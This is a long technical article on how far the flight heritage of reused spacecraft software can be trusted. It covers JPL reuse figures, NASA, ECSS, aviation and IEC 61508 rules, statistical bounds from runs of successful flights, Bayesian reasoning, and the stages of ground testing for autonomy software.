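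JPL has mostly cloned software from earlier missions, and its plans have tended to overstate how much could be reused. The team behind SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, assumed 83 percent inheritance both at the start of the project and at its critical design review, but the final figure was 32 percent. Other projects have inherited much more. The Perseverance rover's software for the cruise to Mars and the landing was 87 percent unchanged from that of its predecessor, Curiosity, and its surface software was 56 percent unchanged. The two rovers landed by largely the same method but had different work to do on the surface.

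JPL built shared core software to break the cycle of cloning, and used it on Europa Clipper, a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, and on Psyche, a mission to a metallic asteroid. Clipper's first estimate assumed 39 percent inheritance, with changes to a third of the inherited code. By the preliminary design review, the estimate had fallen to 5 percent, and the actual figure was lower. Mikaelian and colleagues also say that Clipper assumed no inheritance of code, and took only about 5 percent from the design of older core software. By either account, Clipper used very little of the older code unchanged.

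The shared core also split into two versions because the Clipper and Psyche teams each adapted it under pressure to meet their own deadlines. Planners of a Mars sample-return lander then expected to inherit from both. Proposal writers who cite the heritage of "the JPL core" therefore have to specify which version they mean.

Part of a copied module's flight record may no longer apply when the software around it changes. JPL's older systems responded to events and let urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones. Clipper gives each component fixed slots of processor time within a cycle that repeats every second, which makes timing more predictable and helps contain faults. But a module that used to run whenever its priority allowed must now finish its work in its slots, and flights under the old scheduling can't show that it will.

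Cloning saves less work than people expect. Mikaelian and colleagues used a cost model to estimate the effort that Clipper's software would take. With no inheritance, the estimate was 1,849 work-months. Using the shared core as is would have reduced it to 1,436, while cloning the core and modifying it would have reduced it only to 1,730. They add that JPL treats a module as new code once 50 to 60 percent of it needs to change, because modifying old code is slow and error-prone.

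NASA's official thresholds are lower. According to NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, people commonly call an off-the-shelf program modified once at least 5 percent of it has changed. NASA considers the program new development if more than 30 percent of the code changes or if the developer adds new code.

These percentages help managers estimate work and classify software, but they are a poor guide to whether a flight record still applies. Ariane 5's inertial software would have scored close to zero on any of these scales. A one-line change to Parker's tilt response would leave more than 99.9 percent of the program untouched but could invalidate the record of that response. However small a change is, an engineer has to trace which functions it can affect and retest them.

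### What past use can earn under different rules

NASA does not automatically reduce testing for software that has flown before. *Use of Commercial, Government, and Legacy Software* requires projects to verify and validate reused software to the same level as new software for the same purpose. With a commercial operating system, a project needs to test only the features it will use. For off-the-shelf communications software, NASA advises projects to disable unused functions or show by analysis and testing that they are safe. The same advice would have helped with Ariane 5's leftover alignment function.

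A hardware accident shows why heritage designs need the same scrutiny as new ones. In September 2004, NASA's Genesis capsule crashed in Utah with its samples aboard because its parachute had not opened. The fault was in the circuitry for a switch that should have sensed the capsule's deceleration. Managers and reviewers believed the circuitry was a heritage design and therefore needed less scrutiny. Lewis and Speece wrote that the project would probably have avoided or caught the error if it had held the design to the standards for new hardware.

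The Aerospace Corporation has separate advice for hardware and software. For hardware, Speece and Lewis (2012), in *Objective Reuse of Heritage Products*, introduced a score called the heritage readiness level. It compares the old unit with the new mission's needs in five areas:

- whether the performance requirements are stricter
- whether the design has to change
- whether the environment is harsher
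- whether the manufacturing will differ
- whether the new programme needs stricter controls

A quick assessment considers only these five questions, while the most detailed one has 177 criteria.

Speece and Lewis left software out of this scoring system. They wrote that previously demonstrated performance is "of little to no importance" in choosing software to reuse, because a running program's state keeps changing as it interacts with sensors, people and other systems, and a new system can push it into states that no earlier test or flight reached. They would choose software that the team understands well, through good documents, tools or experienced staff, and then integrate and test it as if it were new. In their view, reuse saves the work of developing a solution but not of testing it. Their own checklist from two years earlier gave heritage more weight. Reviewers using it had to consider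 whether a component was acceptable because it had many users and a long life in operation.

This judgment is too harsh for a close repeat of an earlier mission. If NASA launched a second Parker with the same equipment and the same orbit, the first one's 29 passes would be valuable evidence that ordinary pointing control works. Speece and Lewis's argument is stronger when the software goes into a new system, which is how most reuse happens.

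ECSS takes a middle position on operating experience, which it compares to testing in which nobody controlled the choice of test runs. Such experience can support a claim that software is dependable and help engineers decide where to concentrate new tests. It counts for more if the earlier application was at least as critical as the new one. But ECSS doesn't accept it as proof of safety, because safety depends on the whole system. ECSS also wants the record to exist early in the project, rather than have a supplier assemble it later to justify a choice already made.

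The European handbook borrows many of its criteria from aviation, particularly from Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook*, which was written for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but isn't official certification policy. ECSS lists 14 attributes, most of which bear on the premises of the heritage argument. These include changes to the software and hardware during service, the similarity of old and new uses, and the ability to detect and report errors. Aviation's large fleets help with the last of these because their operators report problems through established channels.

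Aviation regulators also give credit for a record of good development, as distinct from good operation. FAA's *AC 20-115D* sets conditions for reusing an earlier development process. The process must have no known deficiencies, and the developer must have used it for software in a certified product at a level at least as high as the new software's. A developer can meet both conditions with a program that has never flown.

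IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industries such as chemicals, gives more credit for past use. A supplier can claim that a component is "proven in use", and a successful claim can replace evidence that the developers followed the standard's own process. The supplier must analyse operating experience with one specific configuration and show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the safety function in question. The old conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the supplier must analyse any differences. This could suit a valve controller with thousands of identical copies in similar plants. Few spacecraft programs have enough copies, or enough steady use, to qualify.

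### Five changes to a flown program

Suppose a team wants to use Parker's control software and autonomy engine on a spacecraft that will orbit Venus. A real project would probably change many things at once, but the effect of each change is clearer when considered separately.

| Change | Which premise it breaks | What the team must retest |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler | The software is the same: the source matches, but the compiled program differs | The full existing test suite on the flight computer, with a comparison of old and new results; timing and memory use |
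| New processor | The software is the same, and so is its timing | Everything in the row above, plus peak workload, the order of tasks, restarts, switching to a backup and responses to errors |
| New parameter table | The software is the same, for each function that reads a changed value | Those functions just above and below each new limit; rules that could now fire together |
| New sensor | The operating profile matches | The range of every quantity that depends on the sensor; missing, frozen and false readings; full control loops with the real sensor |
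| New destination | The operating profile matches, and often the old flights exercised the right functions | Complete simulated missions; functions that Parker seldom or never used; functions that the new mission doesn't need |

A new compiler weakens the flight record the least. The control method, thresholds and expected inputs stay the same, so Parker's flights still show that the design works. But the new compiler may round numbers differently or arrange memory in a way that exposes an old mistake. The team can check for this with fairly little work if it has Parker's original test procedures, data and results, an item on Lewis and Speece's checklist.

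A new processor usually requires a new compiler and changes how long each task takes, so a concurrency bug that never appeared on the old processor might appear every day on a faster one. Parker has five seconds to regain control after a reset. A Venus mission would need to measure its recovery time again and work out a new limit, because a craft near Venus can probably drift for longer without harm.

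Changes to the parameter table are easy to underestimate because every line of code can stay the same. If the Venus orbiter normally ran on 300 watts, Parker's sample rule, with its 350-watt threshold, would fire during healthy operation. NASA's Spirit rover had a more serious problem in 2004. Shortly after it began scientific work on Mars, it could no longer run any task that requested memory. NASA traced this to incorrect configuration parameters in two operating system modules that managed file storage. A learned controller's parameters include the network's trained weights, so its flight record doesn't carry over after retraining, even if the code around it stays the same.

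Changing a sensor can cause the same kind of error as on Ariane 5, on a smaller scale. If a new gyroscope can report faster rotation than the old one, the team has to check how the larger values affect every calculation that uses them. Even a proven sensor can require a lot of work. The Space Shuttle programme bought off-the-shelf satellite navigation units designed for aircraft, assuming they would need little adaptation or testing, but fixing problems in the units' built-in software took more time and money than planned.

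The new destination would weaken Parker's flight record as evidence more than any other change, even if the team changed nothing else. Parker's rule for turning on its instruments applies only when the spacecraft is within a quarter of the Earth–Sun distance from the Sun. Venus orbits at about 0.72 of the Earth–Sun distance, so the rule would never turn them on there. It would still meet its specification and pass all its old tests, but the instruments would stay off until someone on Earth turned them on.

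Other functions would matter more. A Venus orbiter could pass through the planet's shadow on many of its orbits and have to run on batteries each time. Its low-power response, which may never have run on Parker, could then become routine. The team should test that response as if it were new software, with the real batteries and the longest shadow the orbit allows.

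## How much a run of successful flights proves

If an engineer has confirmed that all four premises of the heritage argument hold, the remaining evidence is a count of demands, all of them successful. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much that count proves, which is usually less than people expect.

### The zero-failure bound

If the software has the same probability, p, of failing on every demand, and the result of one demand doesn't affect the next, then n demands in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

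Nobody knows p, but a clean record makes large values hard to believe. If p were 0.5, ten successes in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand fluke. If p were 0.01, they would happen about nine times in ten. By convention, engineers often reject every value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

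This is the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure per demand.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95 percent upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.21 |
| 29 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

For long records there is a shortcut: divide 3 by the number of successes.

One successful flight rules out almost nothing, because even a program that fails 19 times in 20 has a one in 20 chance of passing. After three successful flights, a program could still be one that fails more often than it works. One real trial, in which software made decisions in flight but controlled nothing, lasted thirteen flights. Even if all thirteen succeeded, the software could still have a failure rate of one in five.

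If each of Parker Solar Probe's 29 passes of the Sun counts as one demand on its ordinary pointing control, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per pass is about one in ten. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take 2,995 passes without a failure, or more than 700 years even on the probe's shortest orbit of 88 days.

The bound is the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the count alone. It leaves out the design, the analysis and the ground tests, which are the reasons hardly anyone who knows the spacecraft would put its chance of failure on the next pass as high as one in ten. The "95 percent" is not the probability that p lies below the bound. To state that probability, an engineer has to say how likely the different values of p seemed before the first flight.

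A single failure raises the number of demands needed to support the same one-in-a-thousand claim from 2,995 to about 4,740.

### Why operation alone cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so engineers testing one copy could expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

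Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

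The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a system that runs once a second has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli also calculated that a voting system could easily run for 100 years without a joint failure and still be hundreds of times less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

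Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from the good news and considered what it allows an observer to predict. If a program has run for a time T without failing, and the observer has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

T / (T + t)

Under this rule, a program has an even chance of working for as long again as it already has, so one that has worked for a thousand hours has an even chance of working for a thousand more. If Parker's control software had run unchanged and without failure for eight years, the rule would give it an eight-in-nine chance of getting through the ninth year and an even chance of reaching sixteen.

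Someone who wants even odds that software will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before testing starts, because the test adds very little evidence.

An uncrewed spacecraft doesn't need an airliner's reliability, so these figures overstate how much evidence it needs. But it also has a far shorter flight record, so a claim of one failure in a thousand can be as hard to support for a planetary probe as a claim of one in a billion is for an aircraft.

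The 1993 papers set no fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, which depends on the system and on how much they can test it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people often credited them with a hard limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that marked each answer right or wrong could be trusted.

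Many autonomous decisions on spacecraft are rare, which may make the software easier to test on the ground. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could support a one-in-a-billion claim if a program received one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. At one input an hour, the testing would take almost 32 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. But rare decisions make the flight record weaker evidence, since a mission that needs one decision a month provides only 12 demands a year.

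The industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but it also warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

### What prior evidence adds

Engineers always have more evidence than the flight count, because they have read the code, run the tests and seen what the same team built before. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine that knowledge with the flight record. They assign each possibility a starting probability, multiply it by how likely the record would be if that possibility were true, and rescale the results to add up to one.

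Suppose that before the first flight an engineer sees only two possibilities, and gives them even odds. Either the software is fault-free, or it fails one time in ten. It then succeeds 13 times in a row. Fault-free software was certain to do that. The faulty version had a probability of 0.9^13, or about 0.25. The probability that the software is fault-free is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.80

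This is much more encouraging than the bound of 0.21, which came from the same 13 flights. The difference comes from what the engineer assumed. An engineer who began with a 10 percent chance that the software was fault-free would raise it to 30 percent after the flights, and one who began with 90 percent would raise it to 97 percent.

The other assumption, that faulty software fails one time in ten, matters even more, because successes are strong evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. If the faulty version fails only once in a thousand demands, it too will almost certainly produce 13 successes, so seeing them raises the probability that the software is sound only from 50 to 50.3 percent.

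In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define fault-free, or "perfect", software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment. They consider only software simple enough for that to be possible. Some spacecraft software might qualify, such as a short rule that turns off a heater. It would be hard to give Earth Observing One's autonomy software a 50% chance of being perfect, given its estimated ten or more remaining defects.

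A supplier's earlier products might justify a higher starting probability, but they are also few in number. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had met its reliability goal on all n previous projects. With no other information, the probability that it will succeed on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes in four projects, the probability is five in six. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

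In the earlier example, an engineer who treated a successful project as a fault-free one could start with a five in six probability that the new software has no fault, and 13 good flights would raise it to 95 percent. Combining the two kinds of evidence helps, but the result still depends on the assumption that faulty software would fail on one flight in ten, and the supplier's history provides no evidence for that figure.

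### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

In a full Bayesian analysis, the assessor must assign a starting probability to every possible value of the failure rate p. Few engineers could say how much likelier a failure rate of 0.002 is than one of 0.003, yet such choices can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the worst result that any set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs could produce.

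For example, suppose an assessor is prepared to say only that the software has an even chance of being perfect. If it is imperfect, p could be anything. After n successes, the probability of failure on the next demand is

p(1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n)

The chance of failure on the next flight is greatest at an intermediate value of p, because a clean record makes a large p implausible and software with a tiny p seldom fails. After 13 successes, the worst value of p is about 0.09, which gives about a 2 percent chance of failure. The one-in-ten figure in the earlier example happened to be very close to this worst case.

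After about 280 successes, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to one in a thousand. That is far fewer successes than the 2,995 required by the zero-failure bound, but the two results support different claims. The one-in-a-thousand chance is an average over the possibilities that the software is perfect and that it isn't, while the zero-failure bound doesn't account for possible perfection.

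The method gives no such benefit to an assessor who has no starting belief. If the chance of perfection could be zero, the worst case is software that nearly always fails but has succeeded so far through extreme luck, and no number of successes rules that out. The starting belief must also come from evidence other than the flights, such as a proof or an inspection of the code, because otherwise the assessor counts the same successes twice.

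The worst case also depends on the question. If the assessor wants to know whether the software is perfect, the worst case is a p so small that perfect and imperfect software produce the same record. The probability of perfection then stays at one half however many flights succeed. To raise it, the assessor has to justify another belief, such as that imperfect software of this kind would fail at least once in 10,000 demands.

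In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. They model failures as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. Spacecraft software often doesn't fit that model.

### What a count of successes leaves out

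A satellite that photographs the same three cities every day makes about a thousand pointing decisions a year, but many of them repeat the same problem. If the software turns the satellite correctly towards one city on Monday, it will very probably do so on Tuesday, so Tuesday's success adds little evidence. Suppose 100 successes consist of ten situations, each repeated ten times with the same result. They then count as only ten independent successes, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 0.26, rather than the 0.03 that 100 independent successes would give.

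Repetition can also cause failure. A program that loses a little memory on every run might handle 5,000 demands perfectly and fail on the next one. Its failure probability, p, is not constant. Butler and Finelli noted that this makes the problem even harder, because engineers would have to estimate p separately for each stage of a mission.

Assessors don't have to assume that successes are statistically independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation. Its version of conservative Bayesian inference gives a bound on the probability of failure even when the assessor suspects that successes come in related groups. The assessor still has to decide how strong those doubts are, which for a spacecraft means examining how much the demands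 on its software differed.

A long record of correct decisions can be weak evidence that a program handles rare emergencies well. Suppose a program has made 1,000 correct decisions, 995 of them routine and five in emergencies. Counting them together gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 0.003 on the probability of a wrong decision. For emergencies alone, the bound is 0.45. If the program met no emergencies, its flight record sets no limit on how often it would mishandle them. If an emergency arises once a decade on average, an eight-year mission has about a 45 percent chance of never meeting one.

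Engineers should therefore keep a separate count for each kind of decision, especially when the consequences differ. The pooled figure of 0.003 fairly describes the program's average decision, but the risk in a particular kind of decision may be much higher. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Faults like these can remain undetected through any realistic number of missions.

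A count of successes omits how close each flight came to failure. If a spacecraft can tolerate a pointing error of two degrees, flights with errors of 0.1 and 1.9 degrees both count as successes. Engineers can learn much more from the size of the errors, particularly if the errors grow from one flight to the next. When a backup rescues the spacecraft, engineers should record a failure of the primary software, even though the mission succeeded.

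Margins are less reassuring for software than for a metal beam, though. A beam that carries its load with plenty of strength to spare will probably carry a slightly heavier one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that digital systems lack this continuity, and that their failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of one measurable stress. A program can point a spacecraft to within 0.1 degrees on every flight and then, after one unusual sequence of inputs, point it in entirely the wrong direction.

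### When an update restarts the count

Fixing a bug usually makes a program better, but it also creates a new program with no flight history. Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. They wrote that engineers would have to run the new version for a long time without seeing it fail to be highly confident that the fix had introduced no new fault. In some large systems, after years of corrections, another fix was about as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

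After a software change, engineers can keep the old count of successful flights for any function they can show the change left untouched, and start a new count for the rest. Restarting the whole count after every change would be too strict.

Starting beliefs about an old version of the software can be unsafe to reuse for a new version, even when the new version is better. Suppose an engineer thought the old software was equally likely to be fault-free or to fail one time in ten. An update has no effect on fault-free software but reduces the failure rate of faulty software to one in 100. The new version then succeeds 100 times in a row.

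If the engineer reuses the old beliefs, the calculation gives a 99.997 percent probability that the software is fault-free, because a program that failed one time in ten would almost never succeed 100 times in a row. But after the update, the faulty version fails only one time in 100, so it would produce the same clean record about 37 percent of the time. The correct probability that the software is fault-free is 73 percent, and the correct chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.3 percent, a thousand times higher than the engineer calculated.

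### When a fleet helps

A fleet of identical satellites can build up a record much faster than a single probe like Parker can. If 1,000 satellites run software that autonomously avoids collisions, and each receives ten collision warnings a year, the fleet meets 10,000 demands a year and passes 2,995 in less than four months. After an update, it can rebuild the record just as quickly.

If each collision warning carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision, a program that ignored 2,995 warnings would have about a 74 percent chance of no collisions. An absence of collisions therefore proves almost nothing about the software. To judge whether it succeeded, the operator has to check whether each manoeuvre was necessary, whether it reduced the risk, and whether it sent the satellite towards something else.

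The demands may also be less varied than you would expect from the number of satellites. When one object breaks up, its debris can trigger hundreds of similar warnings. A solar storm can expand the upper atmosphere and cause similar errors in the whole fleet's predicted paths at once. Each event is a valuable test, but it is closer to a single demand than to a thousand. Satellites of different ages, in different orbits and meeting different kinds of traffic, make a better sample than a thousand neighbouring satellites.

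Outside spaceflight, service records from many copies of a system have supported strong reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of the Bell telephone network's switches, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from the records of very many switches, so it wasn't available when the first one was installed.

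Even an airliner fleet can't provide enough evidence for the strictest requirements. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a system that fails dangerously once in a billion hours has about a 10 percent chance of failing that way in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million hours of flight. If the fleet flew all those hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three per 100 million hours, still 30 times the permitted rate.

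### How NASA trades flights for analysis when it certifies rockets

NASA's formal rule for giving credit to a run of successful flights applies to rockets. The *Launch Services Risk Mitigation Policy*, NPD 8610.7D (NASA, 2008), is meant to control the risk of launching NASA's uncrewed payloads. It covers launches into Earth orbit and beyond, but not suborbital flights or payloads on NASA's Space Launch System. NASA revalidated the policy in May 2023 and lists its expiry date as May 2028.

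The policy lets NASA accept successful flights in place of some of the analysis it would otherwise require. The more consecutive successes a rocket has, the less examination it needs to reach a given category of certification. NASA can therefore use a fairly new rocket without waiting years for it to build up a record, but it has to examine the design much more closely.

Category 3 is NASA's highest certification for launch vehicles, and the agency requires it for its most expensive and important science missions. SpaceX's Falcon 9 reached it in November 2018. According to Space.com's report, *SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Certified to Launch NASA's Most Precious Science Missions*, officials expect rockets in this category to be 90 to 95 percent reliable.

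Under the zero-failure formula, a rocket would need 29 successful flights in a row to demonstrate 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence from flights alone, and 59 to demonstrate 95 percent reliability. If NASA accepted 50 percent confidence, the requirements would fall to 7 and 14 flights. Few new rockets can fly 59 times before their first important customer, so it makes sense to combine a short flight record with close engineering review.

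A run of successful flights is good evidence for a rocket because every launch is a demanding test of most of the vehicle. The engines have to produce full thrust, the structure has to survive the densest air at high speed, and the stages have to separate. Each new vehicle also contains newly made parts, so a run of launches samples the variation in manufacturing. A quiet month in orbit is weaker evidence for autonomy software, because the emergency responses may not run at all and copies of a program have no manufacturing variation to sample.

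Spacecraft software also has to succeed more times per mission than a rocket does. A rocket makes one ascent, and 95 percent reliability is an acceptable standard. If a spacecraft's software makes 1,000 critical decisions on a mission, each decision needs a failure probability below about one in 19,500 to give the mission a 95 percent chance of success. Engineers could count whole missions instead, but they would need 59 without a failure, and very few spacecraft programs will ever fly that many.

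Part of the rule would carry over easily. A rocket's steering software runs through its main functions on every launch, so its record is nearly as informative as the engine's as long as the rocket and its trajectory stay the same, which they did not when Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4. For orbital software, it would make more sense to count how often each type of demand arose than to count flights, and to credit only the functions that had to respond.

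### The case for long use

Engineers trust old software more than new software, often with good reason, and the arithmetic may seem to leave this out. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Ames and Johnson centres and at JPL, says that a long history of use is perhaps the best single source of trust in complex software, preferably with many separate users and different applications. They wanted to know why mission managers so seldom flew advanced autonomy.

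The argument for flight heritage also rests on what people learn during a long deployment. Developers have time to find bugs and improve the design. Users discover how the software fails and document it. More people become familiar with the software, so the next project can hire someone who already knows it. None of this is captured by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n straight successes if each flight independently fails with probability p, and much of it would still be useful after a failure. A program that has failed five times, with each failure understood and corrected, may deserve more trust than one that has succeeded five times for reasons nobody has examined.

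Having varied users also makes up for some of the weaknesses of simply counting successful flights. Ten organisations will use a program in ways its developer never considered, so they make more varied demands on it than one organisation would by using it ten times as long. They are also more likely to trigger the rare combinations of events that cause software to fail.

This argument has the same limit that Butler and Finelli found in debugging. Long use removes the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini reported that engineers testing a command and control system had run it for about 22 times its estimated average time between failures after 40 failures and fixes, and for about 70 times after 130. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally more running. Use can turn a poor program into a good one fairly quickly, but it takes far longer to make a good program one that a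 mission can rely on in a rare emergency, and longer still to prove that it is.

Freed and colleagues recognised that spaceflight offers few chances to build this kind of history. New aircraft automation goes through extensive flight testing, and when faults appear later, a pilot can usually take over or land. Spacecraft fly less often and have less room for error, so they concluded that testing in operation can't be as central. Developers also tend to build autonomy software either for research or for one particular mission, which is then the first to use it.

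Because autonomy software has little flight history, managers give it few chances to build one. NASA's developers intended the Remote Agent to control Deep Space One for the whole mission, but the agency gave it only partial control, for two weeks in a non-critical period. On Earth Observing One, NASA allowed the autonomy software aboard only after the satellite had finished its planned mission, when there was less to lose. That software was in service for a dozen years, which is very long for spacecraft autonomy, but on one satellite doing one kind of work. Its record therefore lacks the variety of users and applications that Freed and colleagues thought made a long history most convincing.

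## What ground testing can show about software that has never flown

Software that has never flown has no successful flights to count as evidence, so its developers have to create situations for it to handle. On the ground they can create a great many, including emergencies that a real mission might never face. NASA (2021) estimated that design takes only about 20 percent of the time on a typical spacecraft project and teams use the other 80 percent to plan and carry out verification and validation.

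The zero-failure formula also works for simulated demands, as long as engineers draw them at random from the expected operating profile. But the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator. How well it applies in orbit depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real environment. Engineers therefore replace simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time, and watch for changes in behaviour.

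### From a workstation to a robotic arm

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual order of tests. It focuses on AI-based controllers, but engineers test hand-written software in much the same order.

| Test | What is real | Faults it can expose | Faults that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
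| Simulation | Only the program's logic | Poor decisions, missed cases, unstable control | Anything the model leaves out; timing on the flight computer |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The program and the flight computer, or one like it | Late answers, memory shortages, mismatched messages | Faults in real sensors and actuators |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also some sensors, actuators or control electronics | Interface errors, sensor bias, delays in the equipment | Errors in the simulated motion and surroundings |
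| Physical emulation | Also some of the motion, light or contact | Trouble with real images, noise and contact | Effects of weightlessness, long distances and true space lighting |

Simple simulations use textbook equations of motion, so a computer can run thousands of them while the design is still easy to change. More detailed ones add the limits of real equipment, such as the maximum torque of a reaction wheel. Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network controller that chose where a small satellite should point while keeping its sensor away from the Sun. After thousands of simple simulations, the team connected the flight computer to a simulated satellite. Only ten of these processor-in-the-loop tests were run, but they exposed two problems. The controller sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the program contained an error in how it calculated the commands.

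In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real spacecraft equipment exchanges signals with a simulated environment. Hobbs and colleagues ran eight of these tests, using a duplicate of the satellite's attitude-control electronics. Such tests are useful for finding places where two teams understood an interface differently. In *Validation and Verification of LADEE Models and Software*, Gundy-Burlet gives an example from LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that went to the Moon in 2013. The software team put a copy of the spacecraft's electronics in a portable case (the "Travelling Road Show") and took it to the sites where other teams were building instruments and equipment. The team found mismatches during these visits, while they were still easy to fix. Where the team skipped a visit, critical defects turned up later, during spacecraft assembly.

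Physical emulators copy part of the spacecraft's motion. On an air-bearing table, a model floats on a thin film of gas and moves almost without friction, but only in two directions and around one axis, as Ahmed, Bates and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*. A robotic arm can move a model in every direction and turn it around every axis. Because the arm's strong motors move the model to follow the simulation, this setup can test a camera but not the craft's own thrusters.

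The size of the laboratory also limits how realistic a test can be. EPOS, a German facility with two large robotic arms, can reproduce the last 25 metres of an approach, according to *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026). Other laboratories scale distances down. If a metre stands for a kilometre, for example, a one-centimetre error in the arm's position represents ten metres, which makes the test harsh but unrealistic. Equipment that holds up a robot also changes how it moves. Engineers can correct for the added inertia, but friction and air resistance still affect how quickly vibrations die away, according to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026).

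Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford made it easier to find out why results differ between test stages. Changing one setting in their system replaces a simulated sensor with a real one and leaves the rest of the scenario unchanged. If the results differ, the cause is probably the sensor or the model of it. The cause would be harder to identify with two separate test campaigns, which might differ in many ways at once.

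Hobbs and colleagues later reran their ground tests with the flight's starting conditions. The simulated and real attitudes usually differed by less than five degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one pointing task, and the team made the comparison after the flight.

### Why each decision has to affect the next

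A simple way to test a program on its flight computer is to feed it recorded sensor data and check its outputs. This shows that the program starts, reads its inputs and produces outputs on time, but the recorded data doesn't change in response to the program's commands. In closed-loop testing, a simulator models the effect of each command and uses the result to calculate the next sensor reading.

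Suppose a controller is meant to correct a pointing error by commanding an equal turn the other way, but a delay makes it act on the reading from one step earlier. The satellite has been sitting 10 degrees off target. The first command brings it exactly onto the target, but the second still uses the old 10-degree reading and turns it 10 degrees past. The third command uses the reading of zero, so the satellite stays where it is. The next two commands each turn it back 10 degrees, which leaves it 10 degrees off on the original side, and the satellite keeps swinging back and forth indefinitely.

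Suppose an engineer tests the same controller on a recording in which the error falls from 10 degrees to zero and stays there. The controller issues one surplus command and then stops, because the recorded readings remain at zero. The engineer might well mistake this for a harmless lag. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar fault, in which the controller issued commands too often. It appeared only because the simulated satellite had to respond to each command.

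Recordings are still useful when the software's decisions don't affect the data it receives, such as when a program sorts images. They also contain details that nobody thought to simulate. According to Chien, engineers preparing an onboard scheduler for the Perseverance rover tested it on scenarios that included about a year of the rover's operations data.

### Choosing which situations to test

A spacecraft can encounter far more situations than anyone can test, so engineers choose which scenarios to run. The LADEE team worked through each phase of the mission, from rocket separation to science operations, and wrote scripts for what the craft should do. A good set of scenarios includes ordinary operations, plausible problems and extreme values.

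Ground testing is difficult mostly because software settings can combine in so many ways. Three settings with ten possible values each have 1,000 combinations. A carefully selected set of 100 tests can include every pair of values from any two settings, but a fault that needs one particular combination of all three still has a nine in ten chance of going undetected.

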